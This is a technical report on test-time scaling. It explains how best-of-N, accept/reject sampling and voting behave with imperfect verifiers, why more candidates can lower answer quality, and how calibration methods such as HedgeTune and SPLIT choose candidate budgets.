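# When to stop generating candidates under an imperfect verifier

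## How a system generates many answers and picks one

Repeated sampling can improve a language model's answers without retraining it. The model chooses each word partly at random, so asking it the same question ten times can produce ten different answers. A separate step then picks which answer the user sees. Researchers class this method as test-time scaling, which means using more computation when a model answers rather than when it trains. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) distinguishes this parallel form from a sequential form, in which the model reasons for longer or revises a single answer.

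NVIDIA uses the parallel form with its model Nemotron 3.5 Super. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of jobs that an AI agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal, the model makes five attempts at each one. It then compares the attempts in pairs in a small tournament to pick one. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that three attempts per task raised the score by 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points on three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs. That is a small gain for roughly three times as much generation, and much of the rest of this report concerns why such gains are often small.

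### Candidates, verifiers and scores

A candidate is one complete answer sampled from the model. A verifier is whatever judges candidates automatically. It may be a set of unit tests (short programs that run code on sample inputs and compare the output with the expected one), a reward model (a model trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer), a language model acting as judge, a vote among the candidates, or a proof checker. The verifier gives each candidate a proxy score, a number that stands in for true quality. True quality is what the user wants, such as correctness, and the system cannot observe it when it answers. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction between a proxy reward and a true reward in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They attribute the mismatch to the scarcity of good human labels and the difficulty of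 quantifying aims like safety.

Suppose a user asks for a function that finds the median of a list of numbers. The model writes five versions, and the verifier runs each of them on three test lists, all of odd length. A version that fails only on lists of even length passes every test and gets a perfect proxy score, even though it is broken. Real benchmarks have the same weakness. HumanEval, a collection of 164 short programming tasks, has fairly few tests, and a later extension, HumanEval+, adds many more. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) used the original tests as the verifier and the full set to determine whether a program was actually correct. Any program that passed the original tests but failed the full set was a wrong answer that the verifier had accepted.

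Mathematics problems often come with no tests to run. For example, a problem might ask how many ways six people can sit around a table if two of them refuse to sit together, counting rotations as the same. The answer is 72, but forgetting that the two can sit side by side in either order gives 96. Suppose that five of ten candidates answer 96, three answer 72, and two answer something else. A reward model or a judge would have to read the working and detect the error. A vote would count only the final answers and pick 96.

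### Rules for picking one

Best-of-N, the simplest rule that uses scores, draws N candidates, scores each, and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Accept/reject sampling needs only a yes or no for each candidate. It draws candidates until the verifier accepts one, then returns it. Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, returns the most common final answer, which is 96 in the seating example.

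These rules fail in different ways. Best-of-N always returns something, even when all N candidates are bad. Accept/reject sampling judges each candidate separately against a standard, so it can use up its budget and return nothing. Majority voting works only where two answers can match exactly, and two correct programs rarely share the same text. For code, *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (Hu, 2026) treats an exact vote as more of a fallback than a real selector.

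Best-of-N also needs scores that distinguish between candidates, and a verifier may not provide them. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* plots the scores that a language model gave to 180 attempts at 36 terminal tasks, where every task had both successful and failed attempts. Of these scores, 139 lay between 0.45 and 0.55, so very small differences decided which attempt ranked first.

Systems can apply the rules in sequence. In CodeMonkeys (2025), the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab drew ten candidate edits for each software issue, kept the three that passed the most model-written tests, and ran a further selection step on those three.

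### How often the verifier errs

Three numbers describe a verifier that accepts or rejects each candidate. The table shows a hypothetical example in which the model produced 100 candidates for one query, 40 of them correct.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 36 | 6 | 42 |
| Rejected | 4 | 54 | 58 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The true accept rate is the probability that the verifier accepts a correct candidate, here 36 out of 40, or 90%. The false accept rate is the probability that it accepts a wrong one, here 6 out of 60, or 10%. Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, here 36 out of 42, or 86%. Precision matters most to the user, who sees only accepted candidates.

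Precision also depends on the query. Write *p* for the share of candidates that are correct, *t* for the true accept rate and *f* for the false accept rate. Then

precision = *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose the same verifier checks 100 candidates for a harder query, and only 10 are correct. It accepts 9 of those 10 and 9 of the 90 wrong ones. Precision drops to 50%, although the verifier is as good as before.

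Real verifiers can be much worse than the one in the table. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, pooled the verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The judges accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. At those rates, precision would be about 55% in the table and about 17% on the harder query.

Tests can also reject correct answers. CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, comes with solutions labeled correct. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran those solutions through the benchmark's own tests, and solutions failed on 35 of 122 problems. Some of the problems allow several right outputs, but the tests accept only one. Wrongly rejecting a candidate does less damage than wrongly accepting one, since the system can usually draw another, but it uses up an attempt.

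### Finding a correct answer and picking it

Coverage is the probability that at least one of N candidates is correct. If each candidate is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, coverage is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N. For the query in the table, *p* is 0.4, so five candidates give a coverage of 92%.

Iyengar shows that under accept/reject sampling, the chance of returning a correct answer is the chance that the verifier accepts any candidate multiplied by the verifier's precision. With five candidates, the user gets a correct answer 80% of the time, not 92%. Generating more candidates can push the chance of an acceptance towards 100%, but precision stays at 86%.

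The best-known measurement of this gap comes from Brown and colleagues. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that is now out of date, to generate 10,000 answers to each of 128 problems from MATH, the larger collection behind MATH-500. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples per problem raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%. They also tried picking an answer by majority vote, by best-of-N with a reward model, and by a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Iyengar later took a majority vote over their released samples and found that accuracy levelled off near 43%. A system using these methods would therefore have returned a correct answer to fewer than half the problems, even though the model could produce one for nearly all of them.

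The seating problem shows why the vote stalls. If half of the model's answers are 96, then ten candidates will contain about five 96s and a thousand will contain about five hundred. The vote settles on the model's most common answer, right or wrong, and more candidates only make that outcome more certain. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves this and measures the effect on MATH-500, using 256 answers per problem from an even smaller Llama model. A rare correct answer raises coverage the first time it appears but never wins the vote, so coverage climbed to 88% while the vote levelled off at 45% by about the 64th answer.

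A verifier that reads the working could in principle find the rare correct answer. Brown and colleagues checked by hand 105 solutions that reached the right answer on grade-school problems, and over 90% of them followed valid steps, even on problems the model seldom solved. A better verifier might detect this valid reasoning, but the reward model they tried did not.

Newer models succeed more often but show the same gap. In *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, made 32 attempts at each of 100 terminal tasks. Random selection among the attempts would succeed 42.0% of the time, and perfect selection 85.0%. When Qwen3.5-9B scored its own attempts and submitted the one it scored highest, it reached 54.2%. Selecting from the same attempts, GLM-5.2, a much stronger model, reached 64.6%, about half of the possible gain over random selection. On one task from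 a harder benchmark, only one of the 32 attempts was correct, but Qwen3.5-9B scored 31 as successes.

A good verifier closes most of the gap between the accuracy of a single answer and the chance that at least one candidate is correct. Hu drew five programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. The first program was correct 72.3% of the time, and at least one of the five was correct 84.1% of the time. Picking with the tests published with each problem gave 80.5%, while picking from the same candidates with model-written tests gave only 75.0%. The published tests matched the official verdict on 93% of the candidates and the model-written tests on 53%, so the quality of the verifier is the most likely explanation for the difference.

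### Setting the number of candidates

Someone still has to choose N, the number of candidates, and the benefit of a larger N varies widely between queries. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would give a coverage of 96%. Iyengar puts the actual figure at 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Ten candidates may be far too few for a hard problem, even though they are more than an easy one needs.

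Systems usually use a fixed budget, generating the same number of candidates for every query. The designer picks this number in advance, ideally by trying several values on past queries with known answers. This approach is simple, and the system can generate all the candidates at the same time.

A preset budget sets a separate number of candidates for each query before sampling starts, based on an estimate of the query's difficulty. Its weakness is that the estimate can be wrong. Suvarna and colleagues asked models to predict their chance of success before they began. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted 88%, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

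A stopping rule decides after each candidate whether to draw another. Unlike a preset budget, it can use the scores or answers that have already come in. But drawing candidates one after another takes longer, and the scores come from the same imperfect verifier that will make the final choice. A very high score may mean that the system has found an excellent answer or one that the verifier overrates. Preset budgets and stopping rules are both adaptive budgets because the number of candidates depends on the query.

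There is little dispute that an adaptive budget can save computation. In Iyengar's simulations on CodeContests, a system that stopped at the first accepted program solved about as many problems as one with a fixed plan, and used 5 to 25% less computation. It is harder to settle whether an adaptive budget also gives better answers. Each extra candidate could be a good answer or a bad one that the verifier wrongly rates as good, so true quality can fall as N grows. Researchers have defended five views on whether a system should therefore set the number of candidates separately for each query.

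1. Khalaf and colleagues would use labelled data to find the point at which true quality peaks, and apply that one setting to every query.
2. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, would stop once the best score so far is high enough that another candidate is not worth its cost.
3. For questions with a definite final answer, Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, would stop once enough candidates agree.
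4. Another approach, which Iyengar credits to Snell and colleagues in 2024, estimates the difficulty of each query and divides the available computation accordingly.
5. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, would go on sampling and change the rule for picking instead, so that an extreme score from an unreliable verifier carries less weight.

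## Why an extra candidate can lower the quality of the chosen answer

The effect of an extra candidate depends on how the answer is chosen. Accept/reject sampling applies the same standard to every candidate, so a larger budget can only raise the chance of a correct answer. Best-of-N picks the candidate with the highest score, so a larger budget also raises the score needed to win. If the highest scores go mostly to bad answers, the chosen answer gets worse.

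### Accept/reject sampling levels off

For one query, let *p*, *t* and *f* again be the share of correct candidates, the true accept rate and the false accept rate. A single draw yields a correct answer that the verifier accepts with probability *a* = *tp*. It yields an accepted answer of either kind with probability *s* = *a* + *f*(1 − *p*). The system returns a correct answer on draw number *k* if the verifier rejects the first *k* − 1 candidates, which has probability (1 − *s*)^(*k* − 1), and then accepts a correct one, which has probability *a*. Adding these probabilities over N draws gives the chance of success:

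S_N = *a* + *a*(1 − *s*) + … + *a*(1 − *s*)^(N − 1) = (*a*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)^N).

This is Iyengar's product of precision (*a*/*s*) and the chance that at least one candidate is accepted. The same formula also holds for a system that draws all N candidates at once and picks at random among the accepted ones. One more candidate adds *a*(1 − *s*)^N, which shrinks towards zero as N grows but is never negative.

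Suppose *p* is 0.2, *t* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.1. Then *a* is 0.18, *s* is 0.26, and the ceiling is 0.69.

| Candidates allowed | Correct answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.00 |

Wrong answers also become more common, because the system returns an answer more often. On this query, each extra candidate raises the chances of a correct and a wrong answer in a fixed ratio of 2.25 to 1. If a wrong answer does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the system would do better not to attempt the query. When *p* is 0.05, the ratio falls to 0.47 to 1, so whether to sample at all can depend on the query even though S_N never falls.

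With no limit on the number of draws, the system needs 1/*s* draws on average, here 3.8. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) relates the remaining errors to the difference between the two accept rates. The shortfall relative to a system that is always right is (1 − *p*)(1 − (*p*/*s*)(*t* − *f*)), or 0.31 in the example. If *t* equals *f*, the verifier provides no information and the shortfall is 1 − *p*, the same as for a single unchecked answer.

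False accepts matter little when the budget is small. Iyengar proves that they reduce success by at most N times the false accept rate, compared with a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer but still misses some correct ones. In the example, success with two candidates would be 0.33 with such a verifier and is 0.31 with the real one. With twenty candidates, the figures are 0.98 and 0.69. A designer who tests only small budgets could easily mistake the real verifier for a nearly perfect one.

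### Best-of-N can rise and then fall

Best-of-N has no fixed standard, so its analysis starts from ranks. Give each candidate a rank *u* between 0 and 1, equal to the share of candidates for the same query that score lower. The quality curve Q(u) is the expected true quality at that rank. A single random candidate is equally likely to have any rank. The best of N candidates has a rank below *u* only if all N do, which has probability *u*^N, so its rank has density N*u*^(N − 1). Expected true quality is therefore

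V_N = ∫ Q(u) N*u*^(N − 1) d*u*, taken from 0 to 1.

Khalaf and colleagues base their analysis on this identity, and *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) develops it further. Only the order of the scores matters, so rescaling them changes nothing. As N grows, the high-scoring end of the curve matters more. At N = 64, the winner comes from the highest-scoring 1% of candidates with probability 1 − 0.99^64, or 47%, so a verifier could rank the other 99% perfectly and still choose badly about half the time.

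Gui and colleagues also derive the value of one more candidate:

V_(N+1) − V_N = ∫ *u*^N (1 − *u*) dQ(u).

Here dQ(u) is the change in the quality curve at rank *u*. A new candidate alters the outcome only if it ranks above the current best, and quality then changes by the difference in the curve between the two ranks. The factor *u*^N is the probability that the current best lies below *u*, and 1 − *u* is the probability that the new candidate lies above it. Their product is largest at *u* = N/(N + 1), so the effect of the tenth candidate depends mostly on the slope of the curve near rank 0.9, and the effect of the hundredth on the slope near 0.99. If the curve slopes down there, the extra candidate lowers the quality of the chosen answer.

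Suppose a model writes programs and a reward model scores them. For one query, 79% of the programs are wrong and score low, 20% are correct and score higher, and 1% are wrong but so polished that they score highest of all. The probability that the top-scoring of N programs is correct is then V_N = 0.99^N − 0.79^N. This probability is 20% with one candidate and 64% with five, and it peaks at 83% with 14. It falls to 37% with 100 candidates and 5% with 300, because by then the system has almost certainly drawn one of the polished failures.

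Accept/reject sampling could use the same reward model and accept any program with a rank above 0.79. Its precision would be 20 out of 21, or 95%, and generating more candidates would not lower it. The harm under best-of-N therefore comes from selecting for ever higher scores, although the designer of the accept/reject system would have to know what threshold to set.

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the connection exact using the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the true accept rate against the false accept rate as the bar moves from strict to lax. The curve's slope at its strict end, *r*, is the probability that a correct answer clears an extremely high bar divided by the probability that a wrong one does. As the bar rises, accept/reject accuracy approaches *rp*/(*rp* + 1 − *p*), and best-of-N accuracy approaches the same limit as N grows. If 20% of candidates are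 correct (*p* = 0.2), the limit is 69% when *r* is 9 and 20%, the same as choosing at random, when *r* is 1. In the program example, *r* is 0, so the limit is also 0.

When a verifier gives only two scores, as when unit tests either pass or fail a program, all the passing programs tie and best-of-N chooses among them at random. Iyengar shows that its accuracy then approaches the fraction of passing programs that are correct. In the median function example with three tests, generating a thousand candidates instead of ten would not make best-of-N more likely to choose a broken program over a working one that also passed. Best-of-N can exploit the top of the score range only if the verifier gives different scores to the candidates there.

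Results at small budgets are not enough to determine the true quality of the candidates a verifier ranks highest. Gui and colleagues prove that if two quality curves differ only in the top fraction δ of ranks, V_N differs by at most Nδ times the range of true quality. At 64 candidates, even a complete reversal of quality in the top 0.01% would shift accuracy by less than one percentage point. Dorner and colleagues prove a stronger result for accept/reject sampling with an adjustable threshold. Any record of accuracy up to a given budget is consistent with both a verifier that ends at 0% accuracy and one that ends at 100%. They saw a milder version on a grade-school mathematics question, where verifiers that performed alike at small budgets diverged at large ones.

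### When high scores stop being informative

Whether the quality curve turns down at the top depends on the verifier's errors. Gui and colleagues start from a simple model in which the score equals true quality plus a random error that does not depend on quality. A very high score can then come from a good answer with a large error or a bad answer with a slightly larger one. The score is informative only if the slightly larger error is much rarer.

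The table shows the results for answers that are either right (quality 1) or wrong (quality 0), in equal numbers. Gaussian errors follow the bell curve. Laplace errors become less common more slowly as their size increases, at a constant exponential rate. Student-t errors, here with three degrees of freedom, are heavy-tailed, so enormous errors are rare but far more common than under the bell curve. All three have scale 1. Errors do not depend on quality except in the last column, where they are Gaussian but twice as spread out on wrong answers as on right ones.

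| Score | Gaussian | Laplace | Student-t | Gaussian, wider on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% | 67% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% | 1.5% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% | under 0.1% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% | under 0.1% |

*Chance that an answer with the given score is right.*

Under Gaussian errors, a higher score is always better evidence of quality, so the chosen answer's true quality keeps improving with N, but slowly. For right-or-wrong answers, Gui and colleagues show that the error rate shrinks roughly like e^(−√(2 ln N)/σ), where σ is the spread of the verifier's errors. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 makes the exponent only 1.4 times larger. With a perfect verifier, the error rate would be (1 − *p*)^N, which falls far faster.

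If the verifier's errors follow a Laplace distribution, each one-unit increase in the size of an error makes it rarer by the same factor. Beyond a certain point, a higher score adds no information about quality, so the quality of the chosen answer plateaus. The plateau is above the average of all candidates, so choosing the top-scoring candidate still helps, but additional candidates are no longer worth generating.

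When the verifier's errors are heavy-tailed, the quality of the chosen answer rises with the first few candidates, then falls back to that of a random candidate as more are added. An error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so a score of 100 is little evidence that the answer is good. Gui and colleagues calculate where quality peaks when half the candidates are right and half are wrong. For Student-t errors with one, three and five degrees of freedom, the peaks are at 5, 11 and 22–24 candidates. The peak comes earlier with fewer degrees of freedom because the tails are heavier.

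A more accurate verifier delays this fall but does not prevent it. Gui and colleagues ran simulations with true quality spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, and varied the correlation between score and quality. When the errors were very heavy-tailed (2.5 degrees of freedom), raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak in the chosen answer's quality from 12 candidates to 32, and reduced the drop from the peak to 512 candidates from 0.50 to 0.30. When the errors were nearly Gaussian (30 degrees of freedom), quality was still rising at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually fall.

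Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) had already contrasted light and heavy tails in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They focused mainly on training, but also considered a system that keeps only answers scoring above a threshold. They proved that as the threshold rises, the expected true value of those answers returns to the ordinary average if errors are heavy-tailed, but grows without limit if errors are sufficiently light-tailed and true value has no upper limit. When they used a reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, the scores looked approximately Gaussian.

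That finding is only partly reassuring. Both proofs assume that errors are independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate this. The last column of the table shows how selection can then fail even without heavy-tailed errors. An extreme score requires an extreme error, and such errors occur mostly on wrong answers, so a high enough score is strong evidence *against* the answer. Gui and colleagues prove that in this case, as N grows, the quality of the best-of-N answer approaches the quality level with the noisiest scores. If bad answers have the noisiest scores, the result is worse than picking at random.

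In their simulations, this happened within 512 candidates. When noise was largest on bad answers, quality fell at four of the six correlations they tried. The largest fall was 1.94, more than the 1.73 between average and best quality, so the system must have ended up worse than choosing at random. In another of these four cases, the verifier's rank accuracy, which measures how well it orders candidates overall, was still 0.83. A verifier that does well on typical comparisons can therefore still fail among the top-scoring candidates.

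Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both groups have Gaussian scores, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. Going from one candidate to two helps if correct answers have the higher mean. With very many candidates, the group with the larger spread wins. Quality therefore rises and then falls if correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. The best wrong score catches up with the best correct score at roughly

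N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

N* is a rough crossover point, not the exact turning point, and it is extremely sensitive to the difference between the standard deviations. With means one unit apart, N* is about 7 if the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and about 3,000 if they differ by 0.25.

Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score the large sample collections of Brown and colleagues. Correct answers scored higher on average, but wrong answers often had a larger spread of scores. The conditions for an eventual fall in quality therefore seem common. But N* grows quickly as the difference in spread narrows, so the fall may often require more samples than a real system would generate.

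### How many times quality can turn

If true quality has at most one turning point, a designer can find the best N fairly easily by increasing N until quality stops improving, with no risk of missing a higher peak further on. Khalaf and colleagues claim to prove that there is at most one turning point for any true reward that is bounded and non-negative. They conclude that only four shapes are possible: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and steady decline. HedgeTune, their procedure for choosing N, relies on this result.

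The claim is too strong, as a simple counterexample shows. Let Q be 0 up to rank 0.5, 1 from there to 0.99, 0 from there to 0.9999, and 1 above that. This could describe a query on which polished wrong answers outscore ordinary correct ones, but a very rare, excellent answer outscores everything. Integrating gives

V_N = 0.99^N − 0.5^N + 1 − 0.9999^N.

| Candidates | Expected true quality |
|---|---|
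| 1 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 |

Quality peaks at 0.93 with six candidates, drops to 0.05 at about 460, and then climbs towards 1. It therefore changes direction twice, although the reward is bounded and non-negative. Smoothing the sharp steps slightly gives almost the same numbers, so the steps don't cause this shape. Khalaf and colleagues also predict the shape from the slope of the quality curve at its two ends. If the flat stretches tilted very slightly upwards, their rule would predict steady improvement, but quality would still collapse between the two ends.

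The proof misapplies a theorem about sign changes. Under the theorem, if a fixed function of *u* changes sign once, its weighted average changes sign at most once as N grows and the weights shift. But the proof applies the theorem to the true reward multiplied by 1/N + ln *u*, which is not a fixed function because it depends on N. The factor 1/N + ln *u* changes sign at rank 0.37 when N = 1, at 0.90 when N = 10, and at 0.99 when N = 100.

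Gui and colleagues prove the weaker result that V_N has no more turns than the quality curve Q. It can have fewer, because selection can smooth out a turn in Q. The counterexample reaches the limit, with two turns in each curve. V_N is guaranteed to have a single turning point if Q is single-peaked, meaning that it rises up to some rank and then falls.

When the curve has a single peak, the value of one more candidate is a gain from the rising part minus a loss from the falling part. As N increases, the weight *u*^N shrinks faster at low ranks than at high ones, so the loss grows relative to the gain. Once an extra candidate stops helping, later ones cannot help either, so stopping at the first candidate with no expected benefit gives the best N.

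A single-peaked curve is a reasonable guess for one query if the verifier is reliable over most of its range and fails only at the top. It is a much less safe guess for an average over many queries. As Gui and colleagues point out, the curve may peak early for easy queries and late for hard ones, so the average can change direction several times.

Suppose half of all queries are easy, with correct answers at ranks 0.5 to 0.95, and half are hard, with correct answers at ranks 0.99 to 0.9999. Accuracy peaks once for each kind, at 4 candidates for easy queries and about 460 for hard ones. Average accuracy across both kinds rises to 0.40 at five candidates, falls to 0.23 at forty, and rises again to 0.47 at about 460 before its final decline. A designer who stopped at the first peak would miss the higher one. Using the same number of candidates for every query gives at most 0.47, but using 4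 for easy queries and 460 for hard ones would give 0.85 if the system could tell them apart.

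## One budget for every query, set from labelled data

A system answering a query has little information about whether 4 candidates or 460 would be best. It has only the candidates and their scores, and the scores alone cannot distinguish an excellent answer from a bad one that looks good.

A designer can take past queries, generate many candidates for each, and label which ones are truly good, using reference answers, human experts or a judge too expensive for everyday use. Averaging over the queries estimates the true quality of best-of-N at each N, including any harm from proxy exploitation. More queries make this estimate more precise, and with 1,000 the standard error of a measured accuracy is at most 1.6 percentage points. More scores on a single query don't help in the same way, because the same flawed verifier produces them all. This is the best argument for choosing one N in advance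 and using it for every query.

### How HedgeTune finds the turning point

Khalaf and colleagues built HedgeTune to choose this budget. It requires candidates that each have a proxy score and a measure of true quality, and it works in three steps.

1. Replace each proxy score by its rank *u*. Plotting true quality against rank gives an estimate of the quality curve Q(u).
2. Treat N as a continuous number and differentiate the expected true quality of best-of-N:

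   dV_N/dN = ∫ Q(u) (1 + N ln *u*) *u*^(N − 1) d*u*, taken from 0 to 1.

3. Approximate the integral by a sum over the labelled candidates, search numerically for the N at which it equals zero, and round to a whole number.

Raising N shifts weight from candidates below rank e^(−1/N) to candidates above it. The derivative is zero when this shift doesn't change average quality.

One of their test cases has an exact solution. The quality curve is proportional to *u*^12 (1 − *u*), which peaks at rank *u* ≈ 0.92 and falls to zero at the top rank. Expected quality V_N is then proportional to N/((N + 12)(N + 13)), which is largest when N² = 156, or N ≈ 12.5. If the peak of the quality curve is 1, expected quality is 0.19 with one candidate, 0.68 with 12 or 13, and 0.27 with 100.

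A zero derivative identifies the best N only if V_N has a single peak. The earlier counterexample has a peak at six candidates and a trough near 460, and the search could return either. A designer can avoid this risk by computing the whole curve. If a query has M labelled candidates, sorted from lowest score to highest, the candidate in position *j* is the highest-scoring of N random draws with probability C(*j* − 1, N − 1)/C(M, N), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The same labelled candidates give V_N for every N up to M, and the designer can choose the N with the highest value.

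### Tests with small reward models

Khalaf and colleagues first tested HedgeTune on a deliberately flawed proxy. They had Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, write 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and they treated a reward model's scores as true quality. Their proxy agreed with those scores except among the top 5% to 20% of summaries, where it reversed the order. True quality rose and then fell, and HedgeTune found the peak, but they had designed the proxy to produce one.

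In Khalaf and colleagues' second test, the errors came from training. They took an existing dataset of 1,000 prompts, each with 12,600 responses from a Pythia model, and treated scores from AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, as the true quality. They trained much smaller proxy models, with 44 million parameters, to predict which of two responses AlpacaRM scored higher. They used between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, either clean or with 25% label noise to imitate disagreement among human raters, and repeated each run with four random seeds. Each proxy scored all the responses to 800 prompts, about ten million in total.

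The curves differed widely between proxies. True quality sometimes rose and then fell as N increased, even with clean labels, and this pattern was more pronounced with noisy labels or fewer comparisons. With some proxies, generating more than one candidate lowered true quality, so the best N was 1. With others, true quality fell or stayed flat at first and improved only at large N. An N copied from another system could therefore be a bad choice, even if the two verifiers differed only in their training data.

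These results provide less evidence of how well a calibrated N carries over to new queries. Khalaf and colleagues report the peak of each curve, not the performance of the chosen N on fresh prompts. Gui and colleagues later tested this by choosing caps on N with half of their data and evaluating them on the other half. The "true" quality in the Pythia test is also another model's score, which made it practical to collect ten million labels, far more than human raters could supply.

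Labels can also correct the verifier. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) extends HedgeTune's calibration from one number to a set of weights. The method rates each candidate by a weighted sum of reward-model scores and language-model log-probabilities, and adjusts the weights to raise true quality on a small set of calibration prompts. Weights can become negative, which makes a verifier useful even if it consistently prefers worse answers. HedgeTune can at best ignore such a verifier by setting N to 1.

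### Planning a whole budget from a pilot

SPLIT, a planner that Iyengar published in October 2026, uses labels for the broader problem of dividing a given compute budget per query among models, candidates and verification.

The planner starts from a labelled pilot, typically 8 to 64 candidates for each of several dozen tasks, along with the verifier's verdicts. From these it estimates how success rates vary across tasks, how often different models fail on the same tasks, and how often the verifier accepts correct and wrong candidates. It then goes through a list of configurations, each specifying one model or a mixture of two, and either a number of verifier calls per candidate or an acceptance threshold. The budget B sets the number of candidates at B/(*c* + *kv*), rounded down, where generating a candidate uses *c* of the budget and each of its *k* verifier calls uses *v*. SPLIT predicts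 each configuration's success rate by averaging the formula for accept/reject sampling or best-of-N over the estimated range of tasks, and picks the configuration with the highest predicted rate.

Iyengar calibrated SPLIT on half of the tasks in each benchmark and tested it on the other half. Across the settings, it came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best configuration in hindsight. Each fixed rule of thumb lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting, even if it did well in others. In the table, GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and the losses are averages over several budgets.

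| Setting | Loss with SPLIT | Fixed rule | Loss with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, simulated verifier | 0.54 | Always use the strongest model | 12.35 |
| CodeContests, published tests | 0.62 | Always use the strongest model | 0.94 |
| MATH-500, model judges | 0.06 | Ask one judge per answer | 0.10 |
| GPQA, model judges | 0.02 | Ask one judge per answer | 2.58 |
| SWE-bench Verified, model judge | 0.33 | Accept any score above 0.5 | 2.62 |

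*Percentage points below the best configuration in hindsight.*

The large loss on MATH occurs because the smallest budgets don't cover even one answer from the strongest model, so the rule returns nothing. SPLIT instead generates three answers from a smaller model and solves 36% of the problems at the smallest budget.

SPLIT chooses well even when its forecasts are poor. On MATH, its worst forecast at each budget was off by 11 points on average, yet its choices lost only 0.54 points. An error that affects every configuration equally does not change their ranking. If two configurations would solve 60% and 58% of tasks, and SPLIT predicts 70% and 68%, it still picks the better one. This helps when the labelled sample is small, but the evidence for it is empirical. With 70 calibration tasks and 70 test tasks, Iyengar's mathematical guarantee only limits the loss to about 60 points.

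The planner also needs a suitable model of the verifier. On SWE-bench Verified, a version of SPLIT that assumed the same true accept rate on every task lost 2.36 points, almost as much as the fixed threshold did. The version in the table lets both accept rates vary with the task. Choosing automatically between the two versions lost 0.56 points.

### Whether deciding per query adds anything

All of these comparisons are between plans that treat every query alike, so they show that a plan fitted to labels beats a rule of thumb, but not that it beats an adaptive budget. Iyengar tested adaptive budgets separately, in simulations on CodeContests. One policy kept SPLIT's plan but stopped work on a problem once the tests accepted a program. Another also gave the saved compute to problems that had no accepted program yet. A third updated its estimates after every rejection and used its next unit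 of compute wherever a correct, accepted program seemed most likely for the compute required.

| Policy | Problems solved | Budget spent |
|---|---|---|
| SPLIT's fixed plan | 9.1% | 100% |
| Stop at the first acceptance | 9.0% | 87% |
| Stop, and move the savings to other problems | 9.5% | 100% |
| Re-plan after each rejection, with a shared budget | 9.7% | 100% |
| Best fixed plan in hindsight | 9.7% | 100% |

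*Averages over four budget sizes.*

Re-planning only matched the fixed plan that turned out best on the test problems, but nobody could have identified that plan without the test results. Re-planning solved 0.56 points more problems than the plan SPLIT actually chose, with the same total compute. About two thirds of that gain came from stopping early and reallocating the unused compute. The rest, which came from re-planning itself, was too small to distinguish from chance.

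The experiment therefore modestly supports using adaptive budgets to allocate compute. It cannot show whether they prevent proxy exploitation, because it used accept/reject sampling, where extra candidates never lower the chance of a correct answer. Adaptive budgets also had little room to help on this benchmark, because none of the models ever solved most of the problems and the published tests rarely accepted a wrong program.

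### What the labels must cover

A calibrated N is reliable only while the queries, the model and the verifier stay similar to those in the labelled sample. A model upgrade can therefore invalidate the calibration, which Khalaf and colleagues describe as a one-time step. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o, whose mistakes were harder to catch. An N tuned for Vicuna-7B would be based on a false accept rate far too low for GPT-4o.

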